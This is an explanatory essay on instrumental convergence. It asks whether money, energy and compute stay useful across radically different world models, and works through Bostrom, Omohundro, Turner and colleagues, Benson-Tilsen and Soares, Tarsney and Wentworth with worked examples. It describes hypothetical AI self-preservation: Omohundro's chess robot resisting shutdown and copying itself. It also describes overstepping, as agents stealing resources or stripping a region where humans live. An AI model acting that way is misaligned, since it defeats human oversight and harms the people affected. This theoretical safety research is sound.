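# Which resources keep their value across radically different world models

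## What it means for a resource to keep its value

A resource is anything that can enable an agent who has it to do more. Common examples are money, energy, computing power, influence and knowledge. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for nearly two decades about whether such resources are useful to an agent whatever its goals, because if they are, researchers could predict something about advanced AI systems without knowing their goals. They have paid much less attention to whether these resources are useful whatever the world is like. A resource worth having under an agent's old world model could be worthless if the world is a computer simulation, follows different laws from the ones the agent has relied on, or contains none of the objects the agent believed in.

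Bank deposits are a convenient example because people have already held them in a simulated world. Users of Second Life, an online virtual world, trade in Linden dollars, and in 2007 roughly 250 of these bought one US dollar. According to Live Science's *Bank Run*, a Second Life bank called Ginko Financial promised interest of more than 40 percent, and thousands of residents opened accounts. MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007) reported that the operator, Linden Lab, banned gambling that summer, which removed about 5 percent of the virtual economy, and that a run on Ginko followed. Ginko restricted withdrawals and turned the deposits into "perpetual bonds", which ceased to exist in October. "There is not a whole lot that is fake about this," Robert Bloomfield, a business professor at Cornell, said in The Week's *A virtual bank crisis*. A lawyer's estimate in MIT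 Technology Review put the losses at up to US$700,000, and other reports gave US$750,000.

The depositors knew all along that the bank and the currency were simulated, and their balances held value anyway. They lost their money to an ordinary bank failure. Suppose someone with an ordinary savings account comes to believe that the whole world, including her bank, is a simulation. Her savings still pay the rent, but they may no longer do everything else she wanted them for. The philosopher David Chalmers puts the probability that we live in a simulation at 25 percent or more, and Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, observes that a probability that high should affect practical decisions. He asks whether it would then make sense to give money to charities that protect places the donor will never visit. If the simulation computes only what somebody is looking at,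 there may be no distant forest for the money to protect.

The saver is an agent, meaning that she chooses actions based on what she wants and believes. Suppose she wants the forest to survive for its own sake. Its survival is then her final goal, and her savings have instrumental value if they help her reach it. A world model, or hypothesis, is an account of what exists, what her actions do and what she will observe. She can hold several at once, each with a probability. Her prior is the set of probabilities she starts with, before she gets new evidence.

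### Two ranges in one definition

The debate usually starts from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what anyone could predict about a highly intelligent agent without knowing its final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The things he proposed were self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources.

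That definition covers a range of goals and a range of situations, and most later writers have worked on the goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes three restatements of the thesis by other philosophers, two of which keep the final goals but leave out the situations. The formal work also focuses on goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in a 2021 paper, take an environment with fixed states and fixed effects of actions, and measure an agent's power in a state by how well its best policy would do on average across many possible reward functions. J. Dmitri Gallow begins with a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry on an online forum, varies the goals but holds beliefs about the universe fixed, counting a strategy as convergent if at least 90 percent of utility functions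 seem to favour it "given our beliefs about our universe".

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to covering both ranges. He objects that earlier theorems assume particular environments, such as one made of separate regions with fixed rules for how resources in each generate more. His own results hold for any finite decision tree, with the agent's utility function drawn at random. In the simplest result, an agent choosing between two positions will more likely than not choose the one from which it can reach everything it could reach from the other, plus something more. But the theorem ranks positions, and whether having money puts the agent in a better position depends on the tree, and so on the world. Tarsney suggests that "all-purpose" resources such as money, energy and compute might improve an agent's position whatever its goal, but concedes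 that this involves quite a bit of idealization.

Bostrom seems to use "situations" mostly to mean different positions within a world like ours, where the agent may or may not have rivals, mature technology, or reliable experts to consult. He says that a resource's value depends on what an agent can use it for, and hence on the available technology. Only two footnotes go beyond such differences. In one, an agent changes its ontology (the kinds of things that exist according to its world model) and has to carry its goal over into the new one. In the other, a superintelligent agent takes seriously the possibility that it lives in a simulation, and its instrumental reasons depend on which kind of simulation it thinks it might be in.

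*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) is the clearest attempt to hold the goal fixed and vary the world, an approach that Levinstein and Rushing think the debate has overlooked. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, the bus might break down, and only one of them has money for a taxi. She is more powerful in their sense because her plan can survive the breakdown. Most of the changes they consider are similarly ordinary, such as an employer going bankrupt or a programming language going out of fashion. The taxi money helps because taxis exist and their drivers accept cash. If the range of worlds includes some with neither taxis nor cash, it is an open question whether any resource would do the job that money does here.

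### A measure of value across worlds

Take one agent with one final goal, and a utility function that scores every outcome by how well it serves that goal. For a world w, let B(w, r) be the best expected utility the agent can attain there with resource r, and B(w) the best it can attain without it. The value of r in w is the difference:

V(r, w) = B(w, r) − B(w)

The standard measure of the value of information, which Bostrom gives in another footnote, has the same form: the expected value of the best decisions made with the information, minus that of the best decisions made without it. To get the value of r across worlds, weight each world's figure by the agent's probability for that world and add:

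V(r) = Σ p(w) · V(r, w), summed over every world w

Suppose the saver's utility is 1 if the forest is standing in fifty years and 0 otherwise. In base reality, meaning a world that is not a simulation run inside another, her savings raise the forest's chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent, so V is 0.10. She gives base reality a probability of 75 percent. She gives 15 percent to a simulation that runs the whole forest, where her money does just as much good, and 10 percent to one where unvisited forests do not exist and her money does nothing for them. The total is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0, or 0.09. Her savings lose a tenth of their value, even though she sees a 25 percent chance that her world is simulated. The size of the loss depends more on how she divides that 25 percent between the two simulations than on the 25 percent itself.

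A positive V is a modest finding because the formula leaves out price, and an agent may be able to get the same benefit for less some other way. An example on LessWrong is a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which is better than staying at home but worse than a $400 ticket from another seller. A positive V also doesn't imply that the agent will pursue the resource. Thorstad separates the claim that something would help to realize a wide range of goals from the claim that agents would pursue it, and notes that money would serve many of his own goals although he would not rob a bank to get it. V can be negative, but only if the agent can't ignore the resource without loss, as when a hoard attracts thieves.

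The sum relies on two assumptions that are stronger than they look. One is that a single utility scale applies to all worlds. Within one world the unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by a thousand doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. In the sum, though, the same multiplication can make that world's term outweigh all the others, and the agent's choices within each world don't determine how to convert utilities between worlds. Tarsney gets a common scale by stipulating one finite set of outcomes for all his decision trees. An agent that is unsure what exists has no such set to start from. If it wants paperclips and finds itself in a world without them, it might score every outcome there as zero or look for the nearest thing to a paperclip, and V(r, w) depends on which it does.

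The other assumption is that the agent learns which world it is in before it uses the resource, since B uses the best plan for each world separately. If the agent doesn't learn this in time, the formula overvalues resources that must be used differently in different worlds. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and two machines, each of which gives an 80 percent chance of success in one world and none in the other. For an agent that has nothing else, enough cash to buy one machine is worth 0.8 by the formula, but only 0.4 if the agent must buy without knowing which world it is in. The formula also undervalues resources that work in either world without this knowledge. Suppose the agent already has the cash, and r is a third machine that gives an 80 percent chance of success in both worlds. The value of r by the formula is zero, because an informed agent would have bought the right machine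 anyway, but r raises an uninformed agent's chance of success from 40 to 80 percent.

### Three ways of losing value

V(r, w) can fall to zero, or nearly zero, for different reasons. One is that the resource does not exist in the new ontology. If someone spends decades storing up merit for an afterlife and then learns that there is no afterlife, the merit never existed, and they were always in the same position as if they had stored up none.

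A resource may also still exist but do nothing under the new rules. A world is rule-altered if its laws or mechanisms differ from those the agent has relied on. Linden Lab's ban on gambling was a small change of this kind, since the owner of a Second Life casino could have kept every table and still lost the business. A world without combustion would be a more drastic change, because coal could no longer serve as fuel. A resource in a rule-altered world may keep some lesser use, however, as coal would still be heavy and could serve as ballast.

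A resource can also exist and work but lose value because the world may end or start over before the agent benefits from it. Suppose a simulation has a 5 percent chance of ending in any given year, and that nothing the agent owned matters once it ends. An investment that pays out after one year keeps 95 percent of its value. Under the same rules, one that pays the same amount after twenty years keeps 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent.

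These cases call for different responses. Using a resource early helps if the world may end soon. If a resource no longer serves its old purpose, learning the local rules can reveal a new use for it. Neither response helps a believer whose merit never existed.

### Weak and strict fungibility

Traders call goods fungible when one unit can replace another. A resource is fungible across worlds when an agent can use it under each of several world models. In the weak sense, the resource has some use in every world on the agent's list, so V(r, w) is always above zero. In the strict sense, its exchange rate against other resources is also similar in every world. An agent who would give two units of another resource for one unit of it in one world would give about two in the others.

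Suppose savings are worth 0.10 in world A and 0.01 in world B, while a well-stocked workshop is worth 0.05 in both. Both resources have some use in each world, so they are fungible in the weak sense. But savings are worth two workshops in A and only a fifth of a workshop in B. An agent that gives A a probability of 50 percent values the savings at 0.055 and should prefer them to the workshop. If it gives A a probability of 40 percent, it values the savings at 0.046 and should prefer the workshop. A change of ten percentage points in the prior reverses the choice, even though the agent's goal stays the same.

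If savings had been worth two workshops in both A and B, they would have been worth two workshops under every prior, because a ratio that is the same in both stays the same however the two are weighted. A prediction about agents whose beliefs are as unknown as their goals would therefore need strict fungibility. Showing that some resource always has a use doesn't establish that agents with different priors would collect the same things.

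### Four views

The broadest view, which goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom, is that basic resources such as matter, energy and computation help with almost any goal in almost any world. An opposing view is that nothing is a resource by nature, because the rules of each world determine which of its contents are useful. Levinstein and Rushing supply much of the material for a third view, that particular goods gain and lose their usefulness as circumstances change, while knowledge and the ability to change plans stay useful. The last view is that an agent can ignore worlds where no resource works, since what it gathered makes no difference there, and choose as if resources work.

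## The view that resources are useful in almost every world

Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, that a robot that only wants to play chess would fight attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. It would do these things only because they help it play chess. It needs computing resources to run its algorithms, and according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a restatement on Omohundro's website, it could also use money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

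Omohundro gave a reason to expect much the same of other agents in the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). All computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He concluded, in a sentence that LessWrong quotes, that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". The premise is about physics, so it applies whatever an agent's goals are. An agent that wants to count grains of sand and one that wants to make paperclips both have to compute and move things, so both need these resources.

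This explains why an agent needs some energy, but not why it would want more. A diver needs air, but one who already has plenty for the dive gains little from another tank. According to LessWrong's entry, an agent would use every joule it could get if, for every plan, there were a better plan that used one more joule.

Bostrom argued in 2012, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that a highly advanced agent would often have a use for more resources. With mature technology, it could turn basic resources into almost anything it needed for its goal, such as living things, or computers that let it think faster and for longer. Even an agent with a modest goal could use the surplus. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing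 to get the resources and has no better use for them. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to fortify the planet and to compute better ways of running it.

Bostrom also expects getting more resources to become easier. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, launching one could be enough to start colonizing much of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. He argues that even an impatient agent, which values later benefits less, need not eventually give up on expanding, because it discounts what a future launch uses up by the same factor as what the launch brings in. He makes exceptions for agents that lack the technology to expand easily, and for latecomers whose rivals have already taken everything within reach.

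Bostrom's point about conversion can extend from unknown goals to unknown worlds. An agent that can turn raw matter into whatever it needs doesn't have to know in advance whether it will need a dam or a well. But whether the conversion works depends on physics. LessWrong's entry describes a traveller who finds superconducting cables on a distant planet and guesses that intelligent beings built them. The traveller doesn't need to know what the cables were for, because the best way to move energy probably doesn't depend much on how the energy is used. But the traveller can make this guess only because the builders faced the same physics.

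The entry therefore limits its claim to "the most subjectively probable background states of the universe". This makes the view easier to defend, because energy only has to be useful in the worlds to which an agent assigns most of its probability, not in every conceivable world. Energy would be useful in many simulations too, since a chess robot in a simulation that follows ordinary physics still needs simulated energy to move simulated pieces. The claim doesn't cover agents that assign most of their probability to worlds unlike ours.

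### Regions, resources and lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. Their model universe consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every time step, the agent picks an action for each region, and a fixed rule determines the region's next state from its current state and that action.

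The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, according to another fixed rule. Resources the agent doesn't allocate stay in the pool. A resource here is anything that makes an action possible, so it doesn't have to be a physical substance. A technology counts, for example, if an agent needs it to turn ore into steel.

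The agent halts after some number of steps. Its utility is the sum of one score per region, based on the region's final state, and it chooses the strategy with the highest total. If every state of a region gets the same score, the agent is indifferent to that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether the agent would then leave the region alone. Some critics of Omohundro and Bostrom had suggested that powerful AI systems would leave alone the part of the universe where humans live.

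An action is null if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a single region that may need resources to get started, gets back at least what it put in at every step, and produces something new at some step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. This example fits their formal definition only if a single time step is long enough to cover both building the panels and recovering the energy, because the plan must get back what it put in at every step. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to get started.

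Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region containing a cheap lunch. If some optimal strategy leaves enough spare resources for the lunch, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region. To prove this, take the strategy with spare resources and, if it contains only null actions in the region, replace them with the cheap lunch. The agent loses no resources, so it can carry out the rest of its strategy as before, and its utility stays the same because it doesn't care what happens to the region. A free lunch can be added to any strategy, whatever the agent wants elsewhere. But Theorem 1 shows only that taking the lunch is among the best options, and leaving the region alone may be just as good.

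Theorem 2 rules that out under a further condition. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking resources from this one. Suppose a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan in the other regions with utility greater than u, and the lunch needs only resources that the plan leaves unused. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in this region. This is because a strategy with only null actions here gets at most u from the other regions, and the agent doesn't care about what happens in this region, so the strategy does worse than the plan the lunch makes possible.

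Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares about the region a little. If the region's own state can change the agent's utility by at most Δu, the conclusion still holds as long as the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δu. Suppose the agent can get 10 without the region's resources (u) and 14 with them. If the region's state can change its utility by at most 3 (Δu), every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the region's state could change its utility by 5, the theorem doesn't apply.

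### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of positions, and each position holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves an X there permanently. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end, where each region's weight reflects how much the agent cares about it.

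Suppose there are two regions with four positions each. Region G holds four 0s and has a weight of 1. Region H holds 1, 0, 1, 0 and has a weight of 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to get its energy from G by burning one bit for each bit it flips, and G ends up with two 1s and two Xs (burned bits). If it burns all four bits in H, it can flip every bit in G and finish with four 1s. Using H doubles the agent's utility without sacrificing anything it values.

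In general, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as one region has positions, every optimal strategy burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region the agent is indifferent to. A strategy that left two of them unburnt could be improved. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and flip that 0. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burnt at least one bit elsewhere for energy. It could have burnt one of the two leftover bits instead, then used the other to turn the bit it saved into a 1.

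An agent that cares about H may still change it. By Theorem 3, the agent takes energy from H whenever H's weight is below 0.5. With that energy it could make four 1s in G, which are worth more than the two it could make without it plus the most that H could be worth. If H's weight is 1.5, the agent instead burns three bits in G, turns both of H's 0s into 1s and makes one 1 in G. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine humans living in a region like H. People who wanted H to stay 1, 0, 1, 0 would be disappointed in both cases.

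### What the model assumes about the world

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved their theorems for any finite set of rules with this structure, including those of worlds without matter or energy. That is probably the best formal support for the idea that resources are useful in almost every world. But what counts as a resource may differ between those worlds, and the theorems apply only where there is a suitable lunch. To apply them to Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to add facts about Earth. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million joules. They conclude that an agent indifferent to humans would probably not leave this energy alone. They argue that the far larger amount of energy elsewhere wouldn't change that, unless taking Earth's energy used more resources than it provided.

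Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that resources are "never detrimental". This is true in their model because unused resources sit in the pool and affect nothing, so a hoard can't attract thieves and a fuel tank can't leak. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so the agent can strip one region without polluting the next. They acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries between regions.

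Theorem 2 also requires that the extra resources make a strictly better outcome possible. If G had started with four 1s, the agent would already have had the best possible result, and energy from H could not have improved it. An agent can also be stuck with a poor result that no available resource would change. In both cases the resource still makes more actions possible, but none of them improves the outcome.

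The agent's knowledge matters even more for the question of different worlds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that treating a system as a perfect maximizer practically means assuming it is "more or less omniscient, and aware of the laws of physics". Their agent knows every rule and every starting state, so it never has to choose between hypotheses about what burning a bit will do. They expect a less perfect agent to strip the same regions if it could figure out how, but they don't model how it would do that.

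The model gives less reason to think that computing power is useful than that matter and energy are. Its agent stands outside the universe and can work out the best strategy without using any resources, so it doesn't need a faster computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing power by letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources, but they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". They hope that models of agents with limited reasoning will show directly why computing power is worth having.

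### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney leaves out the regions and the energy and considers only what an agent can bring about. A decision tree maps out choices and chance events, and each strategy in it leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An agent's position therefore gives it a set of lotteries to choose from. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when its range of lotteries is wider, and defines "wider" in more than one way.

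Under the simplest definition, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. For example, an agent without money might face a one-third chance of each of three outcomes, A, B and C. With money, it could buy A for certain or spend nothing and keep the original lottery, so it would have more power.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. The draw favours no outcome over any other, it doesn't rule out any range of utilities, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Under Proposition 1, such an agent will more likely than not choose the more powerful position. If the three utilities are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, half of all agents prefer A to the original lottery and take the purse. The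 other half have no use for it and choose at random, so agents take the purse three times in four.

The general proof starts from a lottery that only the better position offers. Because an agent can mix strategies at random, the lotteries in the other position form a convex set, a shape without dents or holes. A flat surface therefore separates the extra lottery from that set, by a standard theorem in geometry. In Tarsney's setting, this means some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in the other position. Slightly different utility functions do too, so the random draw has a nonzero chance of producing one of them. No utility function favours the other position, because everything available there is also available in the better one. Ties go either way equally often, so the odds of favouring the better position are above one half.

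Proposition 2 uses a stricter definition, interiority. The more powerful position has to extend the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the other position's whole set lies inside its own without touching the edge. Suppose the purse can now raise the chance of any one outcome from a third to 40 percent, lowering the other two to 30 percent each. Anyone who cares about the outcome at all gains by buying a higher chance of their favourite. In general, the best lottery in the less powerful position can be improved by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The result is still inside the larger set and has a higher expected utility, so an agent with random goals chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

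Gallow had objected that, on some definitions of power, it is a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but thinks they have consequences. In the situation Proposition 2 covers, an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful position, whatever it wants. With some idealization, the results also apply to survival, since an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get the same lottery it would get if it were dead.

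Proposition 2 relies on the assumption that money, energy and compute help with any end at all, which Tarsney concedes is an idealization. A purse that buys only A meets the weaker definition but not the stricter one, and it may meet neither if getting it means giving up even one lottery. Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely if ever face options that these two definitions can rank. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still be something that agents with random goals tend to seek.

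Suppose, though, that an agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it lives in a world where money has no effect and each outcome has a one-third chance regardless. Spending its purse on its favourite outcome then raises the overall chance of that outcome from about 33 percent to about 37 percent, instead of to 40. The purse is worth half as much, but every agent that cares about the outcome still takes it. So an agent has no reason to turn down a free resource just because it might do nothing.

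### When extra options stop being free

The requirement that the resource be free is essential. In a paper from October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, isolate the part of the argument that needs no assumption about the resource except that it adds options at no cost. Take an agent that can follow any policy in a set Π₁, and give it a larger set Π₂ that contains all of Π₁. Hold fixed its model of the environment, M, its objective, and the history so far, h. If the old policies remain available at no extra cost and keep their values, then:

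sup V(π | M, h) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π | M, h) over Π₁

V is a policy's expected value, and "sup" is the highest value that the policies in a set reach or approach. Adding options can't lower the sup, because the agent can ignore them, but it might not raise it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the inequality doesn't show that a trained system would use its new options well.

The inequality holds separately for each world model an agent might have. If a resource only adds options, its value is zero or more in every world, so its average value is zero or more under every prior. This doesn't establish weak fungibility, because the value may be zero, or strict fungibility, because the inequality doesn't compare resources.

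Acquiring a resource rarely adds options without drawbacks. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it can take time, change the environment, or provoke responses from others that reduce the resource's value. They also stress that an incentive is relative to a model, so an action that looks useful under an inaccurate model may fail or make things worse.

An expedition is deciding whether to take a generator. The generator raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent if there is fuel at the destination, but its weight slows everyone down and lowers the chance to 30 percent if there isn't. An expedition that is 90 percent sure of finding fuel gains 7 percentage points by taking the generator, while one that is 60 percent sure loses 2 points. The break-even probability is two-thirds, so two expeditions with the same goal and equipment should make different choices if their estimates fall on opposite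 sides of it.

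## The view that a world's rules decide what counts as a resource

On the opposing view, every resource is like the expedition's generator, which was worth carrying only if there was fuel at the destination. Matter, energy and money are useful because of particular rules and would be useless under others. If that is right, nobody can list the resources of an unfamiliar world without first working out how it works.

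John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, turned this into a practical question by asking what program could find all the resources in a simulation of a world with strange physics. He called this the measuring stick problem because he wanted something in that world that could measure utility, as money often does in ours.

### Why coherence arguments need resources

Wentworth needed to say what counts as a resource because of coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent must act as if it were maximizing a utility function or else waste something it could use. In his example, a customer pays to swap a pepperoni pizza for mushroom, pays again to swap mushroom for anchovy, and pays a third time to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If each swap costs a dollar, she ends up with the pizza she started with and three dollars less, so no ranking of toppings can explain what she did. The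 argument assumes that payments add up and that having more money is better, all else equal. Without the payments, her behaviour isn't obviously a mistake, since she might just enjoy swapping pizzas.

So nobody can use the argument to look for agents in an unfamiliar world without knowing what counts as a resource there. Suppose something in the simulation keeps shedding blue particles. If the particles are fuel, it is wasteful and probably not much of an agent, but if they are poison, it may be a very good one. An observer who defines resources as whatever agents conserve, and agents as whatever conserves resources, can't identify either, because each definition depends on the other.

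Wentworth's readers offered partial answers. One proposed two tests for a resource: agents can trade it for other things they care about, and they never prefer to have less of it. Both tests require the observer to know what the agents want. Another reader suggested looking for structures that turn small actions into large, distant effects, as when someone moves a few fingers and a bushel of apples crosses the planet, but did not know how to turn this into a method for a world with weird physics. A third asked whether the difficulty of moving from one state to another could be measured by the entropy (roughly, disorder) that an agent is willing to create along the way. Entropy is at least a physical quantity, but the proposal works only if the strange world has something like it and agents there have a reason to create as little as possible.

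Other readers doubted that the question had one answer for all agents. A resource that an enemy controls lowers an agent's expected utility, so the definition may have to specify who controls it. An agent that cares about how events unfold might need different resources from one that cares only about how they end. One reader asked whether a person has resources if she understands the world so well that she would probably succeed at any project, but hasn't yet acquired anything or met anyone.

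One reader also objected that circular preferences look inconsistent even if no money changes hands. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) supports this with a model that has no trades or payments. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has any value. Suppose it can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. This policy can't be optimal unless all final states are equally good, because the agent stays wherever it starts, so each state would have to be at least as good as every other.

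The theorem works without money only because the observer already knows the rules, including which states the agent can reach from which. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a post by Wentworth from the same year, illustrates this with a number game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and the score depends only on the final number. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is a multiple of five, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. From 23, for example, the player can stay at 23 or move to 25, 22 or 70. The value of holding 23 must equal the highest value among those four numbers on the next turn, whatever the final scores are. Wentworth concludes that such conditions are "a property of the environment, not the agent's specific goals".

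The rules of the game also determine which numbers are worth having. The doubling rule gives 20 an advantage over 21, because a player on 20 can jump straight to 40. Under some rules, every policy is coherent, so an observer has nothing to criticize. A commenter on the post described a world where states branch like a tree, with only one path to each state and no way to return to it. The agent never faces the same options twice, so its choices can't conflict.

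### Changing the rules of the Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, an agent gets a unit of energy by burning a bit, which turns the bit into an X, and uses a unit to flip a bit. Suppose the agent starts with no energy and its utility is the final number of 1s in region G, which starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. It is indifferent to region H, which starts as 1, 0, 1, 0. If it leaves H alone, it can burn one of G's 0s, flip the other and finish with three 1s. If it burns two bits in H, it can flip both of G's 0s and finish with four. The table shows what happens after each of three changes to the rules, none of which comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

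| Rules | Most 1s in G if the agent leaves H alone | Most 1s in G if it may burn H |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 |
| Flipping a bit costs no energy | 4 | 4 |
| Burning a bit yields no energy | 2 | 2 |
| Stored energy destroys bits in G | 2 | 2 |

When flipping takes no energy, the agent fills G with 1s and has no use for energy. Burning H wouldn't harm the agent, so Theorem 1 still holds and some of the best strategies burn H. But Theorem 2 doesn't apply, because no amount of energy can improve on four 1s.

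When burning yields nothing, the agent can't gain resources from H. A unit of energy would still be valuable, since the agent could use it to flip a 0 in G, but there is nowhere to get one. An observer who knew only that energy was valuable in this world might wrongly predict that the agent would strip H.

The last change makes it dangerous to store energy. At the end of every step, each unit of energy the agent holds turns one position in G into an X, starting with the 1s. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, new resources arrive only after the step that produces them, so the agent has to hold each unit at least once before using it. If the agent burns one bit in H, it loses a 1 in G and can then use that energy to make a new 1, which leaves G with two 1s, the same number as at the start. If it burns all four bits in H at once, it destroys everything in G.

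Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model allows a rule that makes flipping bits free or one that makes burning them useless. Their theorems remain true under either rule but give no reason to expect the agent to strip H of resources. A rule that makes stored energy dangerous violates the model's assumption that unused resources have no effect. Under that rule, an agent with more energy still has more actions available, but it loses part of what it wanted to act on.

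### Resources relative to free operations

Some physicists define resources relative to rules. In a resource theory, they first list the operations that anyone can carry out freely. A resource is something that nobody can make with those operations alone. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens set out a general framework for such theories in *A Mathematical Theory of Resources* (2016), with chemistry, thermodynamics and communication among its applications. Chitambar and Gour reviewed the quantum cases in *Quantum Resource Theories* (2019).

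One of these cases is entanglement, a connection between quantum particles that two distant laboratories can use to transfer a quantum state. If the laboratories can only phone each other and perform any operation on their own premises, they can't create entanglement between them, so a stored pair of entangled particles is valuable. If they could also send quantum particles back and forth freely, they could make new pairs at any time and would have no reason to store one.

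Heat is similar. If anything at the temperature of the surroundings is free, a tank of water can drive an engine only when it is hotter or colder than the room. The same tank at 80 degrees is therefore a resource in a room at 20 degrees but not in a room at 80 degrees. The free operations also determine how much of one resource an agent can convert into another, so they set the exchange rates that matter for strict fungibility.

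This partly answers Wentworth. A physicist who knows the free operations can work out what the resources are without knowing anybody's goals. But someone has to list the free operations first, and in a simulation with strange physics that may be as hard as finding the resources. Something can also be impossible to make with free operations and still be useless for a particular goal.

### One environment and many goals

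The best-known theorems about instrumental convergence keep the rules fixed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) studies Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. All three stay the same while the reward function, which gives every state a number, varies.

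They define an agent's power in a state s as:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move once to another state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

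Their main argument concerns a fork where the right-hand path offers a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. If any reward function makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes it best to go right. Among all the ways of reassigning the rewards, therefore, at least as many favour right as favour left. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that if the rules stay the same but the scoring varies, agents that maximize their average reward will tend to avoid dying immediately.

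The vote counts every reassignment equally, though a footnote acknowledges that some may be more likely than others in practice. The paper also explains that a developer may be uncertain only about rewards, knowing the environment in which a system will run but not the exact reward function. A developer who is also unsure of the environment has a second kind of swap to consider.

### Two keys

This invented example uses the same arithmetic as Turner and colleagues. A building has three rooms in its north wing and one in its south wing. Key A opens the north wing and key B opens the south wing. An agent may take one key and then enter one room. Each room's value depends on the agent's goal, and the four values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n such rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so key A is worth 3/4 and key B is worth 1/2. Three in four agents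 will take key A, because each room is equally likely to be the best.

Suppose there is also a second world where the locks are the other way round, and the agent has to choose a key before it knows which world it is in. If the two worlds are equally likely, each key is worth 5/8, the average of 3/4 and 1/2. No agent has a reason to prefer key A, whatever its goal, because both keys give it an even chance of getting into each wing.

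If the original world has a probability of 0.8 and the swapped one 0.2, the values are:

- key A: 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.70
- key B: 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.55

More generally, if the original world has probability p, A is worth (2p − 1)/4 more than B. The building is symmetrical when both worlds are considered, so A's advantage comes entirely from the worlds' unequal prior probabilities.

Agents with different goals will still mostly agree if they share the same prior, p. Three in four take A when p is above one half, and three in four take B when it is below. But if half of a population sets p at 0.8 and the other half sets it at 0.2, the two keys will be equally popular. Both keys are fungible across the two worlds in the weak sense, since each opens at least one room in either world, but not in the strict sense, because A is worth one and a half times as much as B in one world and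 two-thirds as much in the other.

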